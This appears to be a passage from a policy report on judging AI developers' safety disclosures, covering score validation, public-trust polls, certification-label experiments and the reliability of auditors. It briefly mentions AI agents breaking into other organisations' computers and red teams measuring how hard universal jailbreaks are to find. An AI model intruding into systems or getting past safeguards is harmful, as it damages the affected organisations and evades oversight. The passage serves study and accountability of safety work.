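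Developers have some fair objections to the STREAM results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the three reports before the standard existed, so they could not have followed it. Publishing test questions can spoil a test if they end up in a later model's training data, though a single example does little damage. A developer may also prefer to weigh all its evidence together instead of committing to fixed passing marks. Reed and colleagues accept this, but still want developers to register in advance which results would suggest a higher risk, without being bound by them.

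### What would validate a score

Graders could start by publishing how often independent scorers agree before they discuss their marks. High agreement would show that the criteria are clear, but not that they are relevant.

A better check would compare scores with later test results. Graders could score each developer's disclosures about misuse safeguards, and red teams with equal access and time could then measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Neither group should see the other's results until both have finished. With only nine companies, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.7 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Scoring individual models would give more data, but models from one company tend to share safeguards, so they would not be fully independent.

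The most direct test would compare reports on two copies of a system, one with working safeguards and one with a planted fault, such as a classifier that does not run on one platform. The developer's staff would write both reports using their normal procedures, without knowing about the fault, and graders would score them without knowing which was which. If both reports got the same score, the score could not detect that kind of failure. Graders could then add a criterion, such as a count of exchanges screened on each platform, and repeat the test.

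Graders would also have to repeat any of these checks after developers had seen the criteria. A score might predict strong safeguards at first because careful companies happen to write fuller reports, but stop predicting them once careless companies learn to write the same way.

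## Whether transparency changes public trust

Developers often hope that publishing more about their safeguards will increase public trust, which is currently low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. It found that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

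In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

Both polls followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, which may have lowered trust. But trust was already low in Australia in 2025, when 23% of 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

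Most people want someone other than the companies to do the checking, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that when the question mentioned no trade-off, 83% of Americans supported slowing the most advanced AI until people understand its risks better. When Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control, the split was only 49% to 41%.

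The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more robust result, because its 1,202 respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 78% still favoured letting the government audit AI programs and 74% favoured making companies disclose training information to the government on request. The questions concerned AI that makes decisions about things like hiring and lending, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people want done about misuse.

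### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the SARA survey, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argues that AI falls short of this standard by a factor of at least 4,000, or 30,000 by AI experts' estimates. He compares the risk Australians "currently face" to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

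Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times that is 600,000. AI does not kill 600,000 people a year. The number appears to be an expected value, which multiplies the chance of a future catastrophe by the deaths it would cause and spreads the result over the years until 2100. Noetel gives the forecasters' lowest estimate of that chance as 2%. If a catastrophe would kill *D* people, and about 75 years remain, then

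$$\text{ratio to aviation} = \frac{0.02 \times D / 75}{150}$$

Noetel's article does not state a value for *D*, but the ratio depends heavily on it.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Ratio to aviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 270 | 2 |
| 100 million | 27,000 | 180 |
| 1 billion | 270,000 | 1,800 |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 |

On this reconstruction, the headline figure is based on a catastrophe that kills more than a quarter of the people alive today. It also compares actual deaths with a forecast of an event that has never happened. The forecast covers every kind of AI catastrophe for the rest of the century, most of which would involve systems that nobody has built yet. It therefore does not measure the risk from today's models or the quality of anyone's safeguards.

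Respondents who want AI to meet aviation standards may have been thinking of inspections and crash investigations rather than a death rate.

The underlying argument is stronger than the number. Even a catastrophe with a million deaths would put the expected death toll above aviation's, and a pandemic would kill people who had never chosen to use AI, whereas airline passengers choose to fly. The survey is good evidence that Australians want a demanding standard, but weaker evidence of what they would give up for one. In SARA, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. However, a researcher on an earlier wave, quoted in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, did not know whether making the trade-offs more salient would have changed the answers.

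### What happens when people see a label

About nine in ten SARA respondents said that mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would increase their trust. Their answers show that they approve of these measures, but are a poor predictor of how trust would change if Australia adopted them. Survey respondents read about a safeguard in the question and are left to assume that it works. Outside the survey, most people would never hear of it. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,010 people, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan.

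Experiments are more informative, because researchers can show some people a safeguard and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. None of the experiments below tested a safety report or an audit of misuse safeguards. The closest substitute is a certification label, which tells ordinary users that somebody has audited an AI system.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed 302 people a real label that a Swiss foundation awards after an audit against 35 criteria. The label raised trust and willingness to use AI, more so for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis than for low-stakes ones such as music recommendations. But each participant judged AI both with and without the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*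 (2026) reports a similar weakness in its survey experiment, whose participants knew they were in a study and may have answered to please the researchers.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) mostly avoided this by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. They described fictional AI systems, including one that screened job applications, and measured trust on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the label group rated the system's competence.

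| Participants | Label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited mainly through social media | Simple | 0.95 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.06 |
| The same 232 | Listing seven principles | 2.63 |
| 846, from a sample designed to represent the UK | Listing seven principles | About 0.8 |

The UK result is the one to rely on, and it is much smaller than the result for the same label in the previous study. It may still overstate the label's effect, because the researchers told the comparison group that some AI systems had earned a certification label and that this one had not. Part of the gap could therefore be distrust of a system that lacked a label others had earned. The stakes made almost no difference, unlike in Scharowski and colleagues' study.

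Two other studies found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment, found that trust seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined investing an inheritance with one of four advisers: an automated adviser with no stated checks, an automated adviser certified by a reliable agency, an automated adviser with a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account, or a certified human adviser. The checks had almost no effect on trust.

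It is unclear why labels worked in some studies and not in others. Tausch and colleagues mention an earlier theory that a label helps only when trust starts below a certain level. If that is right, labels might raise trust in AI developers, whom most people distrust, more than in an online banking service.

Participants in the investment study reacted much more strongly when the researchers told them whether their investment had succeeded or failed. People naturally judge an adviser by results, though a single result is weak evidence. Judging developers by results would hardly work for biology safeguards, because attempted attacks are so rare that a developer with poor safeguards could go for years without a disaster.

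### Higher trust and better-placed trust

A more basic limit is that these label experiments measure how much people trust a system, not whether that trust is justified. The systems in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments were fictional, so no audit was behind the label. Participants reasonably trusted a system more after reading that experts had verified it, but a developer with inadequate safeguards would get the same benefit if it could obtain the same label.

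Average trust is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose, for example, that half of all developers have adequate safeguards and that 24% of the public trusts each developer. The 24% is the share of people in Quinnipiac's poll who had at least some trust in AI leaders. The other figures are invented.

| | Trust in developers with adequate safeguards | Trust in developers with inadequate safeguards | Average |
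|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Every developer publishes a reassuring report | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reports expose faults | 55% | 5% | 30% |

A poll about AI companies in general would show a large rise in trust in the second row and a small one in the third. But in the second row the public is no better at telling developers apart than before, and more people trust the developers with inadequate safeguards. If only one developer in ten had adequate safeguards, the reports that expose faults would correctly reduce average trust from 24% to 10%.

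Researchers could check whether audits help the public decide whom to trust by running the planted-fault test on members of the public instead of graders. One randomly assigned group would read an audit of the working system, and another would read an audit of the faulty one. If trust rose equally in both groups, the audits would not have helped people tell the two systems apart.

### When disclosure costs the honest

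The best-replicated finding on openness about AI, that people who disclose using it lose trust, is discouraging for developers. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of AI use in Denmark and Romania, describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann that found this effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, labelling an article as AI-written made readers think it less accurate, even though the label didn't indicate whether the article contained mistakes. The wider effects were limited.

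Those experiments concern admitting to the use of AI, not publishing the results of a safety test. The two are most alike when a developer discloses a failure, because both involve volunteering something the audience will dislike. After Anthropic admitted that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors, a casual reader could easily have concluded, without good reason, that its safeguards were worse than those of rivals that had disclosed nothing.

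*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found a more encouraging pattern, though with only 40 participants. Readers trusted news articles less when a detailed note explained how journalists had used AI, but a one-line note did not lower their trust. Both notes made readers check sources more often, and the detailed note had the larger effect. Trusting a little less and checking a little more is a good response, but most readers of a safety report cannot check it, so the extra scrutiny has to come from specialists.

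If developers lose trust by disclosing failures but not by staying silent, they will tend to disclose less than they should. Requiring every developer to report the same things, such as the hours during which each classifier was off, would reduce this loss of trust because readers could compare one company's failures with another's. Certification might also put pressure on silent companies, since De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. That effect would be fair if any careful developer could earn the label, but unfair to a small company with good safeguards that could not afford the audit.

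### Reassurance that nobody reads

Disclosure can also raise trust without giving people a reason for it. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to rate imaginary AI companies with varied descriptions. The table shows how much some of the descriptions raised a company's average rating, compared with the worst option for that feature.

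| Description of the company | Added to rating |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Sees benefits for society and acts on customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Gives selective explanations | 0.87 |
| Follows international standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Makes AI that copes with many complex environments | 0.14 |

Participants read that the company provided explanations but never saw any, and nothing suggested that a layperson would understand them. Yet providing explanations had almost three times the effect of following an external standard and 13 times the effect of making a technology that worked in more situations.

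Their reaction is partly reasonable. A company that explains itself fully gives experts a chance to catch its mistakes, so a reader may infer that it has less to hide. The inference fails if no expert reads the explanation, or if the company leaves out the part that matters. A long risk report could therefore win trust just by being published, and few members of the public will read 186 pages to check whether it deserves that trust. In the experiment, even selective explanations earned more trust than an external standard did, which gives companies an incentive to publish a lot and accept few outside checks.

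### Letting others judge

Most people depend on someone else to judge biology safeguards, even when the evidence is public. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot be enough on its own, because many important details are confidential, often rightly, and take expertise to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues use the term "trust surrogates" for bodies that certify a product on the consumer's behalf. The consumer then has to decide whether to trust the certifier rather than whether to trust the AI.

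The second decision can be made exact in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks a developer's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. An honest checker passes 95% of adequate safeguards and 20% of inadequate ones. A captured checker, one that has come to serve the industry it examines, passes 95% of both. The reader doesn't know which kind of checker examined the safeguards.

| Chance that the checker is captured | Belief in the safeguards after a favourable verdict |
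|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% |

So people who ignore a seal from an institution they distrust, as Wischnewski and colleagues' participants seem to have done, may be reasoning well, and no single certifier will persuade everybody. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. Just Capital (2026) found that 29% of Americans who use AI daily favoured oversight by an industry coalition, compared with 18% of all adults. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, the most popular source of AI labels was an unbiased third party.

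A checker's past verdicts are the best guide to its honesty. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a checker is captured, and that a captured checker would publish an unfavourable verdict only 5% of the time. One unfavourable verdict then lowers the chance of capture to about 11%. If the checker's next verdict, on another developer, is favourable, it should raise the reader's belief in that developer's safeguards to 77%, instead of the 62% it would have reached without the earlier criticism. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are valuable for this reason. A captured checker could criticise something trivial to earn credit, so the criticism has to be about something the developer would have preferred to keep quiet.

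Journalists are good at finding out what a company did and when, as with OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach. They are less reliable on the science, as some coverage of Anthropic's biology cases showed. Independent experts can spot what a safety report leaves out, but they usually have no more access than any other reader. A regulator can demand the missing evidence, but this helps the public only if the regulator publishes its conclusion.

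People can reasonably rely on reviewers who had the access and skill to find a fault, could publish it without the developer's permission, and would lose something by being wrong. A person who knows no virology can often find out who paid for a review and whether the developer could block its publication. If the developer could, a favourable review deserves little weight, however distinguished the reviewers are.
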